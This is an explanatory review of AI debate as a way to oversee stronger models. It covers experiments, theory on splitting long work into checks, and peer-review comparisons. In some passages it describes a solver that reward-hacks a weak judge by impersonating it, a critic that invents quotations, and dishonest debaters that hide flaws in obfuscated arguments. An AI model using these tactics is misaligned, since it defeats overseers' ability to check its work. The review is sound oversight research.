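| Task | Debaters and judge | Solved alone, debater and judge | Change in judge's score with debate | Verdicts based on checking, one adviser and debate |
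|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |

Debate raised the score significantly for three of the five pairings. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain which pairings improved. Two of the code pairings had almost the same gap, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but debate helped only one of them. Debate also helped at the two widest gaps, one of which involved a judge that solved only an eighth of the puzzles by itself. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points but was still significant.

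The researchers found two conditions that separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objection. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge summarised what the critic had said without testing it. The gpt-oss judge checked claims in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, but in 31% when a critic joined in.

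The logic puzzles show how a judge can be far behind and still benefit. Each puzzle gives a few examples, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it. A judge who can't find the rule may still manage to test an objection such as "this rule fails on the second example". Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they had accepted when they heard only the proposer. Replies after the critic's first message made no measurable difference. The researchers caution that they tested only five pairings and that the three successes also involved their most capable models, so general ability may explain part of the pattern.

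A simple model combines these two conditions for a debate between two opposing answers. Suppose a judge working alone is right with probability j. After a debate, it properly checks the decisive claim in a share v of cases, and is then right with probability d. In the remaining cases it goes with whichever side sounds better and is right half the time. Debate helps only if

v·d + (1 − v)·0.5 > j, which means v > (j − 0.5) / (d − 0.5).

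If d is 90%, a judge who would be right 80% of the time alone has to check properly in more than 75% of cases to gain anything. A judge who would be right 60% of the time has to do so in more than 25%, and one who can only guess gains from any proper checking. This is one reason debate does well when the story is hidden, since the judge starts near 50% and loses little accuracy by failing to check.

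Widening the skill gap lowers j, which makes it easier for debate to help, but it usually lowers v as well. Suppose a judge starts with j and v both at 80%, and debate raises its accuracy to 82%. A weaker judge has a j of 60%. If its v is also 60%, debate takes it to 74%, a gain of 14 points. If its v is only 10%, debate takes it to 54%, a loss of 6 points. Whether debate helps the weaker judge therefore depends on how quickly the ability to check declines as the gap widens. A curve of accuracy against general ability mixes the effects of j and v, and it can change direction wherever checking starts to fail.

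### What training the debaters adds

All the debate results so far come from models prompted, but not trained, to debate, and a judge who copes with untrained debaters may not cope with trained ones.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts. The debater argued against copies of itself and learned to prefer the speeches that left the judge more confident in its side. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debater than with the untrained one, although the training did not reward the debater for telling the truth. Training a consultant in the same way did not produce this gain.

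Over the course of training, the number of quoted words in the debater's speeches rose by 96%, while the number in the consultant's fell by 70%. An untrained judge, GPT-4o, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the trained judge did but agreed with it much less about the consultants, which had apparently learned tricks specific to the trained judge.

Arnesen and colleagues also tested whether rebuttal mattered. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates, and 75% when they read two advisers who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Debates with one round, which leave no room for rebuttal, did as well as those with two. This agrees with the finding on code and logic that later replies added nothing. In the original theory, however, a short debate can cover a very long piece of work because the debaters respond to each other's claims, as in the example of counting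 primes. The experiments have mostly measured a different and more modest benefit, that of hearing the other side.

The study also provides little evidence about a wider skill gap. The 8-billion-parameter debater was well below its GPT-4-class judge in general ability, and its only advantage was access to the story. Training made it a better debater, which probably narrowed the difference in skill.

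In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026), the judge was weaker than the model it judged. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model wrote solutions to competition-style maths problems, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether each final answer was right. The judge stayed the same throughout. In ordinary training, the solver was rewarded for the judge's approval. In debate training, a critic also wrote a short attack on the solution and earned whatever reward the solver lost.

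Under ordinary training, the solver's rewards rose but its accuracy eventually fell, because it had learned to exploit the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% under ordinary training and 77.3% under training on the true answers. By the measure that Burns and colleagues introduced, debate recovered about 45% of the gap between ordinary training and training on the true answers.

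The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. They scored how well its verdicts agreed with the truth, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). With a single critique, the weakened judge's agreement fell much faster than the normal judge's. When the solver could also reply to the critic, the weakened judge's agreement started lower but declined at about the same rate as the normal judge's had with one critique.

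This is only weak support for the curve form, in which a wider gap lowers the starting point but leaves the slope unchanged. The result comes from two judges, the weaker of which had an extra round of help, and two points don't determine the curve's shape between or beyond them. A judge that starts lower and declines at the same rate falls to any given accuracy sooner, so training has to stop earlier, and developers without known answers wouldn't know when to stop.

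The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, it wrote longer and longer attacks until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. With the weakened judge and one critique, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. A limit of 150 words may be enough to point out an error in a maths solution, but it could be far too short to explain what is wrong with a month's research, and relaxing it would let the critic win through length again.

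### AI judges as stand-ins for people

Nearly all the evidence on varying the skill gap comes from AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that human judges improved by reading debates about little-known technologies. They gave the same debates to eight AI models weaker than the debater, six of which are shown in the table. Like the people, the models chose between two statements. They were given no instructions about what to believe.

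| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People gained accuracy from the debate, but most of the AI judges didn't. Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant among the AI judges. Five of the six were still far more accurate than people after the debate.

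The starting points explain part of the difference. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so most models had little left to learn from a debate, while people had a great deal. To remove this advantage, the researchers told some models to hold a false belief about each topic. The results were still mixed, with Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy falling from 13% to 8% after the debate and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rising from 4% to 20%. Because these models were also told to stay in character, it is hard to tell whether a change reflects persuasion or the model interpreting that instruction more loosely.

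Carro and colleagues suggested that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debater is intermediate, and Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results gave some sign of the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 might be too close to the debater, and Gemma too far behind. Human judges are hard to place on that scale because they began with less knowledge than Gemma and were presumably further behind the debater in general ability, yet they gained 16 points while Gemma lost 25.

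In the simple model above, this is possible because knowing the answer and being able to check an argument are different abilities. Gemma's 47.5% is about what a judge would score if it gave up what it already knew and went along with whichever side sounded better. With d at 90%, the people's 57.6% corresponds to proper checking in only about a fifth of cases, but they had almost no knowledge of the answer to give up. One rating for general ability can't capture both, so it is unsafe to put people and models on the same scale and read off a prediction, even if the curve for models is right.

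An experimenter who used Gemma as the judge would have concluded that debate is harmful on these questions, and one who used GPT-5.2 would have concluded that it is useful. Neither would have predicted the size of the human gain. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI models, which shows why researchers prefer AI judges. They didn't vary the gap for their human judges, so the human result covers only one gap size.

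AI judges aren't always stand-ins for people, though. Kenton and colleagues (2026) point out that developers may use each generation of models to supervise the training of the next. In that case, experiments with AI judges are direct evidence about the supervisor developers would use, and the gap between neighbouring generations may be small enough to fall within the range already measured. People still have to decide whether to trust the first judge in the chain.

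## Testing whether months of work can be checked in pieces of a few minutes

If researchers could split long work into short checks, which is called decomposition, it would hardly matter how judges' accuracy changes as the gap between people and AI widens. A month of expert work takes 160 hours, or 1,920 five-minute pieces. A judge who is reliable on five-minute pieces could answer questions about the whole month if the pieces together determine the answer.

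Checking every piece doesn't help, because it takes as long as the work itself and the errors add up. If the judge is right about each piece 98% of the time and the errors are independent, about 38 of the 1,920 judgments will be wrong on average, and the chance that all of them are right is less than one in 10 quadrillion.

A recursive debate avoids most of these checks by halving the disputed part in each round, as in the debate about counting primes. The defender of the project's conclusion splits the supporting work in two, the opponent says which half contains a mistake, and the judge decides whether the two halves would support the disputed claim if both were sound. After 11 rounds, only a single five-minute piece is in dispute, and the judge checks it. At five minutes each, these 12 judgments take an hour. The table assumes 98% accuracy throughout.

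| Length of the work | Five-minute pieces | Expected errors when checking every piece | Rounds of halving | Judging time in a debate | Chance of no error in any round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 480 | 10 | 9 | 50 minutes | 83% |
| A month | 1,920 | 38 | 11 | 1 hour | 80% |
| Three months | 5,760 | 115 | 13 | 1 hour 10 minutes | 77% |
| A year | 23,040 | 461 | 15 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 74% |

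Doubling the work adds one five-minute round. If debates worked this way in practice, the fixed-time form of scale invariance would be nearly true, and we could learn most of what we need to know from five-minute experiments.

At the 88% accuracy Khan and colleagues measured after debates about short stories, a judge would get all 11 rounds right only about a quarter of the time. If judges are each right 98% of the time, a majority vote of three would raise the chance of getting every round right from 80% to about 99%, but only if they make different mistakes. If judges always misjudge the same 38 pieces, a dishonest debater can put her mistake in one of them.

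### How a debate narrows a long argument to one step

The theory behind this procedure began with a proof by Irving and colleagues that debate can settle any question in PSPACE. Every such question amounts to whether a game has a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move, and so on, until a quick test H comes out true. One debater chooses the "there is" moves and tries to make H true, while the other chooses the replies and tries to make it false. The judge only has to run H on the finished debate, and with perfect play the result is the right answer.

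Long sequences of work fit this pattern too, because the debaters can argue about the state of the work at its midpoint. In a month-long project, the defender would state what the researchers had established after two weeks. The opponent would then dispute either that claim or the step from there to the final conclusion.

This works only if the position at the midpoint is short enough for the judge to take in. That is easy when the task is counting primes. After two weeks of research, though, the position includes code, data and many half-settled decisions, and a summary the judge can read in five minutes may omit the detail that the second half depends on.

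The halving method also fails when chance plays a part. Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater could choose the random noise in a simulation so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Similarly, researchers often choose between several reasonable ways to clean or group their data, and a series of choices that all favour the same conclusion could pass every five-minute check.

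Irving and colleagues also worried about whether people could follow such a debate. In their example, a judge has to assess a proof thousands of pages long in unfamiliar mathematics. One debater says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. A judge who doesn't know the terms might still check the final inference by its logical form. Because the debater who objected named the *first* mistake, she can't then claim an earlier one. The theory still holds if the judge understands only a few statements at a time, but Irving and colleagues suspected that people working this way would make more errors.

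*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the record the judge has to read. One debater writes out every intermediate result of a computation, and the other points to a result that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location, the disputed result and its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, the location takes log₂(s) bits and the three values take one bit each, for a total of log₂(s) + 3. That is about 14 bits for 1,920 steps and 23 for a million.

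Both proofs assume a judge who never errs and debaters with unlimited computing power. An opponent with unlimited power can always find the mistake, so these results don't cover the case in which the opponent knows there is a mistake but can't find it.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano (2020, *Debate update*) ran into that case when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. Changing the rules fixed several problems, but they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

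For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor from 2 to 89, so she has to defend the claim that none of those numbers divides it. She splits this into two claims, one for the numbers from 2 to 45 and one for those from 46 to 89. An opponent who knows that 8,051 is 83 × 97 disputes the second claim. After a few more rounds of splitting, the judge divides 8,051 by 83 and finds that she lied.

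Now suppose the number is the product of two primes with a thousand digits each. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime, so both debaters know the claim is false. But no publicly known method can find the factors in a practical amount of time. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range in half without knowing where the factors are, and her opponent has to guess which half to dispute.

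In the month-long project, an opponent who guessed in all 11 rounds would reach the faulty piece about once in 2,000 debates. It would take about 1,400 debates to have an even chance of finding it. The final five-minute checks in those debates alone would take about 117 hours, most of the time the project took.

Letting the opponent win by saying "there is a mistake somewhere" doesn't solve the problem, because the opponent could say the same about a sound argument. If neither side can point to a faulty step, the judge can't tell whether the argument is sound or obfuscated. A physicist may be certain that an elaborate design for a perpetual motion machine won't work without being able to say which part of the calculation is wrong.

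### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid the problem is to forbid arguments with steps that the debaters can't check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require the defender to write out everything a person would need to check the conclusion, down to the smallest judgment. The opponent reads it and points to one step, and the judge examines only that step. They call the method doubly efficient because the honest debater does little more computing than the task itself needs, and the number of questions the judge answers doesn't grow with the task.

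In their example, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and deciding which studies those are takes judgment. The AI excludes one study and estimates that three quarters of people would agree that it is flawed. If the opponent objects, human raters examine that study, and the AI wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

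In the theorem, whatever raters would say counts as the truth. The theorem shows that debate can recover the conclusion people would have reached by examining every step, but not that this conclusion is right. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if people answer some questions wrongly.

The opponent also has to predict accurately what people would say about each of the 1,920 pieces. An AI could probably make that many predictions with little compute, so the method looks well suited to a month of ordinary research. It looks much less promising for reasoning no person could produce. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that is short in a form an AI can check may be too long for the AI ever to write out in a form people can check.

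### Assigning probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change the opponent's job so that he doesn't have to find the mistake. The prover splits a claim into sub-claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. She gains when she is right about the direction of his error. In the last round, his estimate is compared with a human judgment.

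Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true but says that one of them is certainly false, so the overall claim fails. The prover can't find an estimate that is badly wrong. If she picks a sub-claim at random, it is probably true, and the estimate is only 10 points too low. If she does the same at the next level, the error is about one point. Obfuscation therefore gains her very little.

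A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover. If her claim requires all ten of its sub-claims to be true, and they are, he can still assign each a 90% probability and reject the claim. Each estimate is only 10 points off, so she gains little by pointing out the errors. The method therefore needs a condition called stability.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all ten of its sub-claims to be right, one error is enough to change it, so ρ is 10. If the conclusion of a month's work needs all 1,920 pieces to be right, ρ is 1,920.

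The theorem says that an honest prover with a stable argument, who knows the answers to her sub-claims, is guaranteed an average payoff of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, where d is the number of levels. A dishonest prover can't reach that payoff on average, whether or not her argument is stable. Without stability, the method may reject true conclusions but still resists false ones. (The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and a version from July 2026 corrects it.)

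With ρ at 4 and five levels, the guaranteed payoff is only 1/4,096 on a scale from −1 to 1. The proof's limit on the estimator's computation grows with the inverse square of that payoff, a factor of about 17 million here. It also grows as 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of sub-claims at each level, which is a factor of about a billion for ten sub-claims. So q has to stay small, although the most stable arguments tend to rest on many pieces of evidence.

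*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. In its method, the opponent can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to single errors. Otherwise he picks sub-claims at random, with probabilities set by the argument's structure. If two thirds of the papers in a field are said to support a false claim, at least a quarter of those papers must be misdescribed, so each random pick has at least a one in four chance of finding a lie. If only 50 papers out of 99 are said to support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and the opponent would have to check all 50.

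Suppose a conclusion rests on 99 papers and each paper rests on 99 pieces of evidence, with two thirds in favour at both levels. Checking all 9,801 pieces at five minutes each would take 817 hours. A debate that follows a random path through both levels would reach a lie at least one time in 16, so 47 debates would catch a false conclusion 95% of the time. The judge would spend about four hours checking the final pieces, plus the time needed to confirm that the evidence supports the claims as stated.

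But the calculation assumes a perfect judge. If the judge is right 98% of the time, an honest debater has only a 39% chance of getting through all 47 checks without a wrongful loss. The organisers would have to tolerate a few losses and run more debates to distinguish a few losses from several.

A conclusion that can tolerate some errors may not need an opponent to check it. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that debate's assumption of two equally able AIs, at least one of them truthful, is realistic. They show how a single AI can prove its result to a judge who checks a sample, provided the result would still hold if a small share of the judgments were wrong. If a conclusion would hold despite errors in 5% of its 1,920 pieces, it can be false only if more than 96 pieces are wrong. In that case, a random sample of 59 pieces would include at least one error 95% of the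 time, and checking the sample would take about five hours.

Much of a month's work isn't robust in this sense. A literature review may be robust, but one bug in the data-loading code can spoil every later result. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate mentions laws and contracts in which a misplaced comma cost millions of dollars. Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgments more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people. Running an important experiment with two independently written programs would serve a similar purpose but take roughly twice the work.

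Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better for fragile arguments if it uses only human judgments, with no access to how people reach them. This limit applies to the questions that the honest opponent and the judge answer between them, so it doesn't set a minimum on human time. An AI opponent that can predict human answers to all 1,920 pieces can find the mistake and show the judge only the faulty piece.

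### Why the theorems don't give a number of minutes

| Protocol | What the proof assumes about the judge | What it assumes about the debaters | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | A fast procedure that never errs | Unlimited computing power, perfect play | Runs one quick test |
| Debate with a count of bits read | Never errs | Unlimited computing power | Reads about log₂(s) + 3 bits |
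| Doubly-efficient debate | Gives each answer with a fixed probability, which counts as the truth | Can write out the whole argument and predict human answers | Answers a fixed number of questions about one step |
| Prover-estimator debate | Gives the true answer to the smallest questions | Honest prover knows her sub-claims, and her argument is stable | Answers one small question per debate |
| Sensitivity-limited debate (Li and colleagues) | Gives the true answer to the smallest questions | Honest debater can answer her sub-claims, and her argument has low sensitivity | Answers one small question per debate, for about ρ<sup>d</sup> debates |

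These asymptotic results describe how the judge's work grows with the size of the task. They ignore constant factors, so "a constant number of questions" could mean three or three billion.

Doubly-efficient debate shows how large a constant can be. When human answers vary, the judge settles a disputed step by collecting 192 × d² × log 100 answers, where d is 150 × K. K measures how strongly the result depends on those answers. If K is 1, shifting the probability of every answer by one percentage point shifts the result by at most one point. The judge then needs about 20 million answers to settle one step, because they have to measure to within a fraction of a percentage point what share of people agree. At five minutes per answer, that would take more than 800 working years.

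The protocol would be impractical with these numbers, but the proof only needed some constant to exist, and a practical version could accept a rougher estimate. The honest side is also guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning, so the judge would have to repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. The method reduces the number of human judgments only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is about 44 for 1,920 steps.

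The proofs also count every human judgment as a single step, whether it concerns a comma or the merits of a research programme. Only experiments can show whether the smallest questions take five minutes and whether people answer them correctly 98% of the time.

### Experiments on splitting work

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used decomposition to train a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the entire book. People gave it examples and compared its attempts at each level. They could judge quickly without reading the book because they could read the summaries of its parts instead.

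The model produced sensible summaries and matched the quality of human ones for about 5% of books. This shows that people can supervise work on material that takes many hours to read while seeing only parts of it. The 5% reflects both GPT-3's writing ability and any quality lost by splitting the task, so it doesn't measure that loss alone. Also, nobody was trying to deceive the judges. A judge who compares two summaries written from the same lower-level summaries can't notice that both omit a scene the model left out at the lowest level. Similarly, a reviewer working from a summary of a month's research couldn't notice that it omits a failed experiment.

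The research organisation Ought worked on a more general version of the idea, called factored cognition. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a person breaking a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time. Ought ran trials in which each worker had only a few minutes. These trials are closer to the 1,920-piece project than the book summaries are, because people did the work themselves under a time limit. They address the theorems' assumption that a workable split exists and that people who never see the whole can each do their part.

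The human debates run by Barnes and Christiano are still the most direct evidence on splitting arguments when one side is dishonest, and their results are discouraging. The prover-estimator paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues notes that obfuscation arose in those debates without anyone setting out to study it. The remedies so far are mathematical, and the experiments in which debate helped AI judges didn't use protocols with probabilities or limits on sensitivity. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models need as little reading as their theory predicts.

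### Pieces that are still matters of judgment

Even when a question is split well, experts may disagree on some of the parts. Bowkis and colleagues consider whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. One part of that question might be how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned test model reveals about the new system. Answering this part takes at least as much expertise as many larger questions, and a wrong answer could invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods assume a single person can judge each part clearly and correctly.

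They also give the main reply to this objection, which is that decomposition can be useful even if the parts remain hard, as long as people judge each part more accurately than they would judge the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true of alignment research.

Splitting a question into easier parts doesn't always make the verdict more accurate, however. Suppose people would judge the whole question correctly 60% of the time and each part correctly 90% of the time. If the verdict depends on getting all 12 parts right, it will be right only about 28% of the time. People would have to judge each part correctly almost 96% of the time for splitting to beat a direct judgment.

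Checking in pieces is much more reliable when separate pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. Suppose nine studies all support a conclusion, and people assess each study correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority of their assessments will be right 98% of the time. So the reply works well for conclusions that rest on many separate lines of evidence and poorly for long chains of reasoning. Stability distinguishes between the same two cases.

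But the errors may not be independent. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that rest on one theory. Dependence can also be hard to see, since three papers may be linked as a group even if no two of them are linked as a pair. Debate handles deductive arguments well, because the judge only needs to know whether the conclusion follows from the parts, but it has no satisfactory way to combine uncertain estimates that depend on one another. Irving and colleagues had a similar worry in 2018 and suggested letting one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They thought this would work if the parts combine as simply as numbers in a sum.

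Bowkis and colleagues propose reducing the number of parts people must check. An AI would periodically design a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. To test whether they do, another AI would see only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. People could then check a handful of results closely. They would still have to trust that the predictions cover the conclusions that matter.

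### Whether checking time grows with the work

A different objection is that novel work takes human effort in proportion to its size, however people divide it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as E decisions, a share ν of which are novel, meaning the AI can't predict what the person wants. People spend effort specifying those decisions, checking the output, correcting errors and dividing the task. Each kind is proportional to E, so the total is (ν + c<sub>v</sub> + c<sub>c</sub> + c<sub>d</sub>) × E, where the three constants stand for checking, correcting and dividing. A better AI makes the constants smaller, but doubling the task still doubles the effort.

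Liang illustrates this with the reliability of long tasks. If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch above 80%, a person has to check every 22 steps. A project of 1,920 steps would then need about 87 checks, and one twice as long would need about 175. If the AI were right 99.9% of the time, the first project would need only about nine checks, but doubling its length would still double that number.

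Liang states that the proportional growth is assumed in the model, not proved. The paper's simulations find the same growth because they use the same assumptions. Liang also says the assumption would fail when a computer can check the output, when one high-level decision settles many smaller ones, or when the AI learns during the task.

The theory of debate contradicts one of these assumptions, Liang's assumption that meaningful checking requires inspecting at least some fixed share of the output. That is reasonable for a person working alone with one AI, but a capable opponent can show the judge where to look. Even without an opponent, if a conclusion still holds when 5% of its pieces contain errors, checking it takes a sample of about 59 pieces, whether there are 1,920 or 19,200. The evidence Liang cites doesn't settle the matter. In one early-2025 trial, AI tools made 16 experienced programmers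 19% slower, but this result doesn't show how checking time changes with the length of a task.

Liang's argument is stronger for choices that depend on what people want. Someone who asks an AI to build an app that earns $100,000 a year may not know until they see the proposal whether they would accept one that is legally doubtful or likely to collapse within months. An opponent can point out such a choice, but can't say which answer is right until the person has decided. If a month's work contains hundreds of these choices, the person still has to make hundreds of decisions, even if the work is divided into five-minute pieces.

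## Comparing the prediction with how people check months of expert work

Journals, mathematicians and standards bodies have long judged work that took other people months or years. They did this without AI debate, so their records can't show how accurate debate would be on long work. But the records do show how people perform at large time ratios without such help, and in which cases a large ratio didn't matter.

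### Planted errors in medical papers

To measure how many flaws reviewers miss, researchers need a manuscript with known flaws. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two. Neither requiring reviewers to sign their reports nor hiding the authors' identities from them made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses they found.

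A larger trial at the same journal added training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial of a way to organise clinical work. All the reviewers reviewed the first paper before the training. One group then had a full day of face-to-face training, another worked through a self-taught package, and a control group had neither. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months after the training and the third about six months later.

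| Average number of major errors found, out of nine | Control group | Face-to-face training | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second paper. On the third, the difference was smaller and no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's starting performance. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has since summarised ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that the training may slightly improve error detection.

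Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that, over the whole trial, 607 reviewers found on average 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in each of the three papers, or about 30%. The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a faulty method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection.

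The reviewers' verdicts were much better than their lists of errors. In the control group, 76% correctly recommended rejecting the second paper. A reviewer can miss six of nine major errors and still know that the paper is bad. Months of competent work are more likely to contain one serious flaw than nine, and a reviewer who misses the only serious flaw will get the verdict wrong.

Suppose half of a set of papers contain one major flaw each and the rest contain none. A reviewer who catches the flaw 29% of the time, the rate on the first paper, and never raises a false alarm will judge about 64% of the papers correctly, compared with about half for a coin toss. True accuracy could be lower, because the trials included no sound manuscripts and so couldn't measure false alarms. It could also be higher because, as Schroter and colleagues acknowledged, some reviewers may have stopped looking once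 they had found enough to reject the paper.

### How large the reviewers' gap was

Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, report that reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a paper if untrained and 117 minutes if trained. If the study behind a paper took one person a month, the time ratio of the work to a 108.5-minute review is about 90. The ratio is about 270 for three months' work and about 1,060 for a year's.

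However, these ratios exaggerate the difficulty of the reviewers' task. Every planted error was in the text of the manuscript, and a competent person doesn't need a month to read a paper and think about its methods. Two hours is close to the time that task takes, so the ratio is not far from 1. Readers who had unlimited time for a short story got 93.5% of the questions right, so under the ratio form of scale invariance we would expect reviewers to find most of the errors, but they found fewer than a third.

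One likely reason is that reviewers had no specific question to answer. A judge who is asked why a character left the spaceship knows which part of the story to look for, but a reviewer who is asked what is wrong with a paper has to think of every way it might be wrong. Reviewing months of AI research is mostly this kind of open-ended search, so we can infer little about it from accuracy on specific questions with four possible answers, even if the judge has plenty of time.

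The larger ratios apply to flaws that can't be seen in the manuscript. A reviewer can't tell from the paper that a researcher dropped patients with inconvenient results from the spreadsheet, and more time with the manuscript wouldn't help. The planted-error trials didn't test flaws of this kind, so they probably overstate how often peer review catches flaws in real work.

### What an opponent would change

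Unlike a debate judge, a peer reviewer doesn't hear from an opponent who has studied the whole record and gains by pointing out its flaws. In the *BMJ* trial, a capable opponent could have told the reviewer that the randomisation was biased and pointed to the relevant paragraph. The reviewer would then only have had to decide whether the objection was right.

None of these trials included such an opponent, but Bruce and colleagues found two trials of something similar, in which a Spanish medical journal added a reviewer to look for statistical mistakes. This raised the quality of the final manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations (95% interval 0.19 to 0.98). Giving reviewers a checklist had no significant effect at the same journal. The AI-written list of things to look up in *Confirmation bias* didn't help either. These results suggest that a person with the right skill helps more than a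 list of what to look for, though the evidence for the statistical reviewer comes from 105 manuscripts at a single journal.

Adding ordinary reviewers helps less than it would if they caught flaws independently. If each had an independent 29% chance of catching a flaw, two reviewers would catch it about half the time. But the *BMJ* reviewers tended to notice the same error, biased randomisation, so a second reviewer would often have repeated the first one's objection and missed the same flaws.

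### Four years with the Kepler conjecture

Journals rarely give referees as much time as the work itself took, but the referees of one mathematical proof got close to that. In 1611, Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, after about six years of work, some of it with his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs, data and results.

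The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of twelve referees. After four years, the head of the panel reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but could not certify all the computer calculations and had run out of energy for the task. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

In calendar time, the ratio was about 1.5, but the referees had other work, and Hales presumably spent far more hours on the proof than any of them. It is not clear that more years would have helped, because the referees could follow the text but had no practical way to confirm by hand what the programs had computed. Someone reviewing a month of AI research is in a similar position if the conclusion depends on code and logs that no one can read in full.

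It is also hard to know how much to trust the 99% figure. The referees were experts who had spent years on the question, and their conclusion turned out to be correct. But the figure was their own estimate of their confidence in a single case, and the judges in one of the debate experiments were overconfident when they felt nearly certain.

Hales was not satisfied with 99%, so in 2003 he started a project to turn the whole argument into a formal proof. A formal proof is checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, generally by a computer because there are so many steps (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). His team finished in 2014. Along the way, they published a list of errors in the original text, none of which overturned the result.

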